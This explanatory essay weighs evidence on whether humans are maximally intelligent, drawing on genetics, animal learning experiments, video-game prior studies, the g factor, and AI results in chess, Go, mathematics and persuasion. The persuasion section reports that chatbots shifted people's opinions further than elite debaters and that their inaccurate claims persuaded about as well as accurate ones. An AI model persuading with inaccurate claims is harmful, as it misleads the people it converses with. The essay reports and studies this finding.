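There are good reasons to think evolution missed better designs. Yudkowsky emphasises that evolution has no foresight, so it can't build a part for later use. He imagines an eye that needs five genes, each carried by one person in five. If people inherit the genes independently, only one in 3,125 will have the complete eye, so selection can't easily favour the set as a whole. An engineer can design all five parts together. It is hard to see how a series of small, useful changes could have replaced neurons with anything like a microchip, however useful a chip would have been.

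Yudkowsky also argues that general intelligence is so recent that the rest of the human mind hasn't had time to adapt to it. He concludes that evolution "often finds good ways, but rarely the best ways". But he warns designers against discarding parts of the mind that look unnecessary, because features that seem accidental often turn out to have a function.

### Untried combinations of genes

The physicist Stephen Hsu has another reason for thinking human intelligence could go much higher, even without new materials. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he says that most of the genetic variation in intelligence is additive, meaning that we can estimate the combined effect of many variants by adding up their separate effects. If intelligence depends on thousands of variants, nobody has ever had more than a fraction of the advantage they could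 provide together.

In a simple model, 10,000 places in the genome affect intelligence, and at each one a person has a 50% chance of having the favourable variant, which adds one point. The average person has 5,000 points, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 50. Among eight billion people, the highest score would be about 5,320. But someone with every favourable variant would have 10,000 points, 100 standard deviations above average. In general, with *n* variants of this kind, the maximum is √*n* standard deviations above average.

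A person with 5,500 of the 10,000 favourable variants, instead of the average 5,000, would be ten standard deviations above average and almost certainly ahead of everyone who has ever lived. The chance of getting all 10,000 is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the fact that no such person has appeared isn't evidence about whether one is possible.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the effects of variants keep adding up. Researchers estimate these effects from people with ordinary mixtures of variants. Suppose two variants are each helpful alone but harmful together, and one person in 100 carries each. Only one person in 10,000 carries both, so in the data they look purely beneficial. A person designed to have every favourable variant would also have every harmful combination of this sort.

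Height shows the danger of extrapolation. Hsu says that its genetic variation, like that of intelligence, is mostly additive. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about seven centimetres, so a man 100 standard deviations above the mean would be nearly nine metres tall. His heart and bones would fail long before he reached that height. Intelligence probably has similar physical limits, because brains need energy, space and wiring, but nobody knows where those limits are.

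Some traits do go far beyond their original range before they hit a limit. Breeders have produced meat chickens that are more than four times as heavy as 1950s chickens of the same age. Many of these birds have leg and heart problems, and side effects like these are the other main worry about Hsu's argument. A variant that improves test scores may also affect fertility, mental health or the immune system, so selecting thousands of variants for one trait could produce thousands of small side effects that add up.

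How serious that is depends on why the variation exists. Many variants may be slightly harmful mutations that selection hasn't yet removed. A person without them might be both cleverer and healthier, with no trade-off between the two. But this would also make the larger numbers less plausible, because removing the mutations would let the brain work as well as its existing design allows without improving that design.

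Geneticists have confirmed part of Hsu's picture. He expected that finding most of the variants for intelligence would take data from about a million people, because many variants have small effects and are hard to detect individually. He had explained this in an earlier talk, *Genetic architecture of intelligence from SNP distance measures*. In 2022, Yengo and colleagues reported about 12,000 variants for height, using data from 5.4 million people. Studies of intelligence have had less data. In 2018, Savage and colleagues used data from about 270,000 people and could predict only around 5% of the variation in test scores. Comparisons between siblings tend to find even smaller effects, partly because parents pass on an upbringing as well as genes. These results support the idea that many variants each have a small effect, but they can't show what happens ten standard deviations above the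 average.

### Whether humans are maximal in their own niche

The most convincing biological argument for Goertzel's bolder claim is that everyone carries some slightly harmful mutations, a few of which probably affect the brain. A person without them could remember a little more or learn a little faster on the same amount of food, and there is no reason to think this would make them worse at anything a forager had to do. Some mutations that look harmful have hidden benefits. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell variant protects against malaria. But it would be surprising if they all did. So a slightly better human is almost certainly possible, and Goertzel's claim is very probably true even if energy use counts.

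It is far less certain how much better than humans something could be in that niche. Hofman's estimate suggests that brains could be much larger, but the extra food they needed might have cancelled out the benefit. A mind that could think several thoughts in parallel might have been much better at hunting or politics, if thinking this way has no hidden drawbacks. Computers avoid most of the brain's limits on size and speed, but they use far more power than a forager could gather. There is no good biological reason to think that the human brain is anywhere near the limit if energy use is unrestricted. With only 20 watts available, the brain is still extremely hard to beat, although physics seems to allow something much better.

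## Experiments on what people and animals learn easily

If an animal's brain favours some tasks over others, the animal should learn some lessons much faster than others, even when they are taught in the same way. However, as Domjan explains in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (2015), many psychologists once thought the laws of learning were universal, so they could discover them by studying any convenient example, such as rats pressing levers or pigeons pecking keys. Doubts grew in 1961, when Keller and Marian Breland, who trained raccoons, ducks, chickens and piglets for amusement parks, reported that their animals often broke these laws.

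### Sweet water, lights and noises

John Garcia came across a similar exception while studying the effects of low doses of radiation on rats. The rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where their water came in plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where it came in glass ones. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste, which the rats had learned to avoid.

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested which cues rats associate with illness and which with electric shock. They gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. They then made some of the rats ill, using lithium or radiation, and gave others a shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste much more than the light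 and noise, while the rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

The reversal makes the result persuasive. If rats simply noticed tastes more than lights, both groups would have learned more about the taste. If illness were simply a stronger punishment than shock, the rats that had been ill would have learned more about every cue.

But Domjan points out that the experiment had no control groups. A shock might make rats wary of lights and noises for a while, and illness might make them wary of tastes, without the rats linking one event to the other. Domjan and his student Van Miller found in 1981 that both effects exist, but that the effect of a shock is gone after five minutes and the effect of illness after six hours.

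They then ran a better experiment. Each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or a sweet taste, and immediately afterwards received either a shock or an injection of lithium. The next day it received the other punishment, so all the rats had experienced both. Four days later, rats that had been shocked right after the light almost completely avoided the spout that produced the light, and so did rats that had been injected right after the sweet taste with the spout that produced the taste. Rats with the other two pairings showed no sign of having learned anything.

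Adult rats might have learned this bias from experience, since bad food often comes before a stomach upset. Domjan and his colleagues therefore tested pups, first at five days old and later at one day old. Rats of that age can't see or hear yet, so the researchers replaced the light with smooth cardboard under the pups' feet. Pups that were made ill avoided the sweet taste but not the cardboard, and pups that were shocked avoided the cardboard but not the taste. One-day-old pups have very little experience, so the bias is probably mostly inherited.

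Domjan thinks that fewer than a dozen studies have tested all the combinations needed to show this effect, compared with about 3,000 reports on taste aversion. But the well-controlled studies have consistent results, and they show a clear case of an inductive bias in an animal. The bias serves rats well because food often makes animals ill and lights hardly ever do. If a flashing light warned of an upset stomach, the same rats would be slow to learn the connection. They might still learn it eventually, since other researchers have taught rats to avoid a taste by pairing it with a shock, though under very different conditions.

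### A video game without its familiar features

People also start with expectations. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much these matter. The researchers made a simple computer game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Nobody told the players the goal. They had up to 30 minutes and earned a dollar if they finished. The researchers then changed the game's appearance, and in one case its ladders, but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

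| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders replaced by plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with patterns that look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice creams instead of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
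| The same patterned background, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among identical-looking decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players lost even more time when they couldn't pick out objects worth investigating, or couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike. With every visual clue removed, they wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the team had to raise the pay to $2.25, which suggests that the 20-minute average understates how hard the game was.

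Dubey and colleagues compare these results with studies of infants. Babies seem to have a basic notion of objects at two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months. Only at around 18 months or later do they learn to recognise particular objects quickly and to tell a safe step from a cliff. The team suggests that the earlier an expectation develops, the more people rely on it. The results fit this suggestion, but they come from a single game, and players took almost the same time on its two slowest versions, not counting the one with no clues at all.

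The main game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so the team compared people with a program on a smaller game. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 inputs. Another 40 played it with unfamiliar textures and took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. The program, which learned by trial and error and had a built-in incentive to explore, needed about four million inputs for either version.

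Hiding the meanings of objects, the objects themselves or the places where a player could walk and climb made no significant difference to the program, so people probably didn't struggle just because the altered games were more cluttered. But when similar things no longer looked alike, the program needed nearly twice as many inputs. Dubey and colleagues think this is because it used a convolutional network, which treats similar patches of an image in similar ways. So the program had its own bias, which its designers had built in. The figures are averages of five successful runs for each version, and they aren't evidence about newer programs.

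People took 11 times as long without familiar visual clues, so these clues explain much of their speed, but probably not all of it. At about 50 inputs a second, the 20 minutes they took comes to some 60,000 inputs, still far fewer than the program needed for a smaller game. The players may have been better learners than the program, but they also still knew that objects fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. When the team turned the whole game on its side, or reversed the arrow keys, the average time rose to about three minutes. Chollet's measure would require separating the players' remaining knowledge from their ability to learn, which this experiment can't do.

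Prior knowledge can also make people do worse. The team made another game with a robot, a princess and some rewards hidden in apparently empty space. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. A one-sentence warning would probably have changed what the players did, but an agent in a truly unfamiliar environment has nobody to warn it.

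People can be better at one goal than another even in the same environment. *Human ≠ AGI* quotes an example from Chollet about the travelling salesman problem. People are fairly good at finding a short round trip through a set of points, but much worse at finding the longest one, where they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point. For a program that compares every possible route, the two goals are equally hard. People have had far more practice at finding short routes than long ones, and natural selection presumably favoured the same skill.

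### A test built from abstract environments

If familiar objects give people such an advantage, a fair comparison with machines might have to leave them out. Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried this with a test derived from the idea of universal intelligence. The player moves around a small network of cells, along with two figures, Good and Evil, that repeat a fixed pattern. Good leaves a reward in each cell it visits and Evil leaves a penalty. The figures appear as neutral symbols, so the player must work out which is which and where Good will go next. The score is the average reward per move, between −1 and 1, and random moves average 0.

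The team tested 20 students and staff from a university department. Each person did seven exercises of three to nine cells, with 350 moves in all, which should take about 20 minutes. The team also ran the tests on Q-learning, a simple, standard program that keeps a table of how well each action is likely to work out in each situation.

The people scored 0.237 on average and the program 0.259, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The published figures are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.05 in the people's favour or 0.09 in the program's. Both tended to score lower when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns.

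Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say they don't consider Q-learning, a very simple program, very intelligent. They blame the test for making people seem no more intelligent than the program when nothing is familiar.

Some of their reasons are specific to this experiment. They had chosen the program's settings by trying 400 combinations, each for 1,000 sessions in random environments, while the people had only a page of instructions. The environments were also very small. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) adds that Q-learning could partly fill in a table of the possible situations. Three figures on nine cells have at most 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 arrangements, but ten figures on 100 cells would have up to 10²⁰, too many for such a table.

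The test also left out much of what people are good at. Each exercise was independent, so people couldn't build on what they had learned in the previous one. Good and Evil never reacted to the player, so skill at dealing with others was useless. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the theory behind the test, which gives most of the weight to simple environments and so leaves little room for complicated interaction. They doubt that a longer version of the same test would help people, since some players already found the harder patterns very difficult and Q-learning benefits from more practice.

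There is reason to distrust this test because its environments suit a method that fails in larger ones. People's poor results alone would not be reason enough, since anyone who rejected every test on which people did badly would always find that people are general. The result is good evidence that people have no great advantage at tracking repetitive patterns on a small network. It provides very little evidence about how wide a range of tasks they can learn, because seven exercises of one kind cover almost none of that range.

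Ordinary IQ tests are a poor way to judge how broad a machine's abilities are. In research from 2003, a fairly simple program scored well on them.

### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

Animal experiments also provide evidence about whether people are the best at every mental task. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) reported that young chimpanzees had a better memory for numerals than human adults. Three chimpanzee mothers and their young first learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in order. In the main test, five numerals appeared briefly in random positions before white squares covered them. The chimpanzee then had to touch the squares in numerical order. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts on average.

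The researchers compared nine university students with the best of the mothers, Ai, and her son, Ayumu. According to Silberberg and Kearns (2009), Ayumu and the students both got about 79% right when the numerals stayed on the screen for 650 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds, too short a time to look around the screen, the students' average fell to about 38%, while Ayumu did almost as well as before.

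The comparison was unfair because Ayumu had practised far more than the students. His results came from 500 trials, after long training on easier versions of the task, while each student did only 50 trials. Silberberg and Kearns trained two people, and both matched him. Two other students later practised the task and beat him by a wide margin.

Four people is a small sample, but one person who matches the chimpanzee is enough to refute the claim that people can't. Ai also did worse than the students' average, so even the original result showed the ability of one young chimpanzee, not of chimpanzees in general. The five-numeral test is therefore no longer a reason to think that chimpanzees have better memories than people. The question isn't completely settled, because chimpanzees have reportedly got 80% right with eight numerals at the same speed.

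Yampolskiy argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that people and animals share some abilities, but that each also has abilities the other lacks. For example, people can't learn to communicate as other animals do, and no animal can learn chess. A clear win for Ayumu would have fitted this view. It would also have been evidence for Goertzel's claim that humans fall short of the maximum, since a chimpanzee's brain is only about a third the size of a human's.

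### What the g factor measures

The evidence for general intelligence in people comes largely from mental tests. People with large vocabularies also tend to be better than average at arithmetic, remembering lists and imagining how a shape would look when rotated. Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in 1904 and named the common factor *g*. Researchers estimate *g* by finding the weighted combination of scores that best captures what the tests have in common. In a varied set of tests, *g* usually accounts for somewhat less than half of the variation between people.

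These correlations count against the idea that a mind is a collection of unrelated talents. They also seem to count against strict trade-offs between abilities. People with good memories don't tend to reason badly, as they would if a better memory always came at the expense of reasoning.

Trade-offs could still exist without showing up in the scores. People with bigger houses tend to have more expensive cars, because some people are richer than others, yet anyone who spends more on a house has less left for a car. Similarly, differences in health, schooling or harmful mutations could make some people better at everything, even if each brain has to divide its resources between different abilities.

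*g*, the general factor of intelligence, doesn't measure how wide a range of tasks people can handle. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* says the name is misleading, because it refers to a correlation between human abilities and not to ability in all domains. Suppose we tested a thousand pocket calculators, many of them faulty, on addition, multiplication and square roots. The ones with flat batteries would fail every test and the new ones would pass every test, so the scores would be very strongly correlated. They would produce a large *g* factor, even though calculators can do almost nothing except arithmetic.

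*g* depends on differences between people, so it also misses things that almost everyone can do, such as recognising their mother, and things that nobody can do, such as picturing an object in 17 dimensions. Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes on this point, adds that intelligence tests include only tasks that humans can do, since there would be no point in setting the others. A strong *g* factor is therefore compatible with large gaps in what people can learn.

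The correlations also don't prove that the brain has a single general-purpose part. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that they could arise from many small, independent processes. If the brain had 100 of these processes, all varying between people by the same amount, and each test drew on 50 at random, any two tests would share about 25. Their scores would then have a correlation of about 0.5, even though no single process contributed to every test. The *metaphor/myth* essay points out that AI systems needn't show the same correlations, so a high score on one kind of test is weaker evidence of broad ability in a machine than in a person.

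### Skills that people didn't evolve for

People have also learned calculus, chess and flying, although natural selection can't have favoured any of them in our ancestors. This is much better evidence of generality than *g* is, because it concerns new tasks and not just differences between people. One person who replied to the *metaphor/myth* essay argues that people can specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution had produced no specialists. The essay's author accepts that a general ability achieves a lot, but answers that human societies took a very long time to gain their current power because each generation had to build on the work of earlier ones.

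Another reply suggests that people can learn a new skill easily only if they can translate it into something their brains already handle. Teachers explain calculus through things a student can see, with a derivative as the steepness of a slope and an integral as the area under a curve. A chessboard is small enough to take in at a glance, and engineers arrange an aircraft's controls so that they feel natural. Merely reversing the arrow keys slowed Dubey's players down. Calculus, chess and flying may therefore make human learning look more general than it is, because people invented or adapted all of them to suit human minds.

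Flying also shows an inherited bias that training can't remove. A pilot in thick cloud can't see the horizon, and in a long, steady turn the inner ear stops registering the turn, so the aircraft feels level when it isn't. Pilots learn when to ignore this feeling and trust their instruments, which present the information they need in a form they can see. Without both the instruments and this training, people would be very bad at flying through cloud, however long they practised.

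Writing makes up for a poor memory in much the same way. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by the usual method takes 100 single-digit multiplications, and the results then have to be added up. Each step is easy, but hardly anyone can keep track of all the digits in their head. With a pencil and paper, the taxi driver in the earlier example would still score nothing in a minute, but could probably get the right answer in ten. The method is an invention that the driver learned at school.

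Writing also lets people use discoveries they would never have made themselves. Nobody had a general method for calculus until the late 17th century, and teenagers now learn it in a year or two. Human brains can't have evolved much in that time, so the difference must come almost entirely from culture. A person who grew up without writing or numbers would have the same kind of brain as a modern engineer but could do far fewer things with it. This makes it hard to measure what an unaided human can do, because much of what people can do without tools today depends on what others worked out using tools.

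Tools don't remove the underlying bias, though. Chollet says that people effectively can't handle four or more dimensions, and nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube. But anyone who knows Pythagoras' theorem can extend it to calculate that opposite corners of such a cube with one-metre sides are √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 metres apart. Algebra lets people answer questions about a space they can't imagine, one calculation at a time. An agent that could perceive four dimensions directly might see the answer at once, and might notice patterns that a person using algebra would never think to look for.

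## Tasks on which machines outperform the best humans

If a machine outperforms the best people at a task, those people haven't reached the limit of what is possible at it. Chess engines, for example, already find moves that strong players would never consider. Machines have outperformed the best people at some tasks in games, mathematics and persuasion, though their advantage sometimes depends heavily on speed, money or human help.

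### Chess and Go

Chess players have Elo ratings, which turn the gap between two players into a prediction. If a player's opponent is *D* points ahead, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) put Magnus Carlsen first in the world in December 2026 with a rating of 2,804, 12 points ahead of each of his two nearest rivals. By the formula, he should score about 51.7% of the game points against either of them. A player with a 400-point rating lead should score about 91%.

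In February 2026, the chess engine Stockfish 18 was rated 3,612 on a *CEGT* list (Schüle, 2026), 808 points above Carlsen. Taken at face value, that gap gives Carlsen an expected score of just under 1%, or roughly one win or two draws in a hundred games. His chance of winning any one game would be even lower, because the expected score includes half his chance of a draw.

The gap between human and engine chess ratings doesn't reliably show how much stronger engines are, because each group earns its ratings by playing its own members. Only rating differences within a group predict results, so adding 1,000 points to every engine's rating would leave the predictions for their games unchanged. An engine's rating also varies between lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 on one list and 3,829 on another, for two variants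 of chess with shuffled starting positions.

Computers can beat the best human chess players. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. In 2009, a program called Pocket Fritz 4 scored 9½ out of 10 against human players in a tournament in Buenos Aires while running on a mobile phone. A phone uses only a few watts, less than a brain does, so power alone doesn't explain why people are weaker at chess. The comparison is a little unfair to the brain, which also has to control breathing and posture.

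In Go, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. The next year, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, had beaten that version of AlphaGo 100–0. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and the older program at 3,739, which implies that the older program would win about one game in 4,000. These ratings come mostly from games between programs, and people have since found tricks that beat some very strong Go programs. Still, the program that beat Lee was evidently far from the best possible play.

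### What players learned from the machines

Professionals had studied Go for centuries, so it would have been reasonable to think they played about as well as humans could. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made in the first 60 moves of their games between 1950 and 2021. It scored each move by using KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the player's estimated chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move KataGo preferred. For example, if those chances were 49% and 52%, the move scored 97 out of 100.

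The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also left familiar sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, the first move that made a game differ from all recorded games was, on average, about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, which removed most of the difference. The gain on a single move is small, but it accumulates because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

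Players could have improved just by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for gains that memory couldn't explain. They found an improvement even among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any recorded sequence. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line. These results suggest that players had learned something more general than a list of openings.

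The study has no control group, and it scores moves with KataGo, a program much like those the players learned from. Some of the measured improvement could therefore mean only that players now choose moves these programs rate highly. But KataGo wins games with such moves, and it is hard to think of another cause that would have taken effect in 2016, after 66 years of little change.

Human brains didn't change in 2016, so earlier professionals must have been able to play better than they did. They competed for money and studied full time, yet their results levelled off well below what people could achieve. A long plateau in another human skill is therefore weak evidence that people have reached their limit.

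Researchers have tried to directly teach people what a chess program has learned. AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero, learned chess without studying any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of internal activity that corresponded to plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI system could learn to use it. They turned these patterns into puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the answer.

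Four leading grandmasters attempted some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Each round had 12 or 16 puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn advance, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left a weakness near the opponent's king that made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing it.

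All four players improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. Nobody took the second test without the lesson, so the players may have improved only because the new puzzles were easier. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) called the human study preliminary when they published the work in a journal. The study is reasonable evidence that humans can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas, as Deutsch would expect, but it is poor evidence about how many they can learn.

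Go players may be learning intuition from AI programs rather than principles. The magazine article *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, as excerpted on a chess forum, quotes the Go professor Nam Chi-hyung as saying that top players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind the programs' moves. One player describes developing a gut feeling instead. Such a feeling can be enough to improve play, but it falls short of the understanding Deutsch has in mind.

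### Mathematics

Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a mathematician may have to invent the concepts a problem needs. According to *FrontierMath*, from the AI-tracking research institute Epoch AI, AI systems still found high-school mathematics challenging in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, they were solving problems designed for top human experts. Epoch's hardest set of such problems is FrontierMath Tier 4, on which the best score was about 5% when it came out in July 2025. In September 2026, the technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and that Epoch considered the set saturated.

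The answers to these problems were already known, so the score doesn't show that Astra is better than the best specialist in each area. But the problems cover many areas, and few mathematicians could solve more than a small fraction of them.

Unsolved problems are a harder test, and claims about solving them have been exaggerated before. In October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found existing papers that solved them.

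An OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős's about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a result the company announced in May 2026. In August, OpenAI announced ten more results from a model called Astra, which wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that this removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* reports that human researchers turned the model's output into papers. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* adds that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems Astra had failed to solve, or what the failures cost.

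Epoch built a test to fill this gap. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, chose the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each problem, without human guidance or internet access, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

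Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a later count.

| Attempts | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, official run | 2 of 68 | At most $300 and 72 hours per problem |
| Each of four other models, official run | 0 of 68 | The same limits |
| GPT-6 Astra, including Epoch's extra attempts | 5 of 68 | Over $220,000 in total |
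| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 of 68 | Mostly undisclosed |

One of Astra's five solutions concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however large n is. Astra disproved this in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384.

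Successful attempts were therefore cheap, but Epoch also paid for the failed ones, so it spent an average of about $44,000 per problem solved. The test may understate the model's mathematical ability. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. Bloom also chose problems to his own taste, including seven about one type of number set, so the score doesn't measure ability across mathematics as a whole.

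Many of the 17 solutions come from the 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Counting each family as one success suggests a success rate of very roughly one in ten, although a family can contain several results and OpenAI left out those it thought insignificant.

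Mathematicians can't yet rely on all of these results. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of them without full verification. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The evidence is more encouraging for the Erdős problems, since Epoch's list links to OpenAI's Lean proofs. Nobody appears to have published an assessment of the whole collection, and someone will have to read the arguments in the manuscripts that lack a Lean proof.

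A machine's proof may be hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and could not understand the paper. If a computer has checked such a proof, people can know that the theorem is true without knowing why. This paper may just be badly written, which someone could fix.

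It is also hard to tell how much people contributed to the results. OpenAI says most of them followed one fixed procedure, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that two of the most prominent did not. Separately, OpenAI claimed in September to have solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians who had been working on it alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

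Despite these doubts, some results are hard to dismiss. Mathematicians had written many papers about the unit-distance conjecture without settling it, and Adamczewski and Bloom call its solution and two others a watershed. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are dramatically changing how people do mathematical research.

### Persuasion

Human minds didn't evolve to play chess or do number theory, so machines that excel at these tasks mainly support Goertzel's weaker claim, that humans aren't maximal in general. Persuading other people is much closer to what human minds evolved to do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 online conversations.

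In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead |
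|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are measured relative to a chat about an unrelated topic. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their scores rose by one point, which could have been chance. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

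In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came from writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so the AI was more persuasive but did not necessarily inform people better.

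The AI's debating results are a real example of the speed superintelligence that Deutsch's argument allows. The AI was only as good as some of the best debaters in the world when it ran at human speed, but it beat all of them at its own speed, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

Typing puts people at a disadvantage, however. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a debater could say nearly 240 words in 95 seconds, which is most of the AI's output. In speech, the AI could also convey only as much information as a listener could take in by ear. People evolved to persuade others face to face, often those who already knew them, but Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text conversations between strangers. So the study doesn't show that machines are better at the kind of persuasion our ancestors practised.

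The effects had also largely faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, usually about ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

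### Many records, but not one record-holder

Each of these results shows that people fall short of what is possible at a particular task. They don't show that any machine is more general than a person, because no single system achieved all of them. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, can't discuss immigration policy.

This objection was stronger when the best examples were game-playing programs. Hackenburg and colleagues used ordinary chatbot models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and simply gave them instructions on how to persuade. Astra, which solved the Erdős problems, is also a general-purpose model. One design can now support expert performance in very different fields, which is evidence that being good at one needn't make a system much worse at the others.

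The persuasion study used different models from the one that solved the Erdős problems. Astra would probably argue well too, but that is a prediction. Outsiders can't test the model behind the October manuscripts on other tasks until OpenAI releases it.

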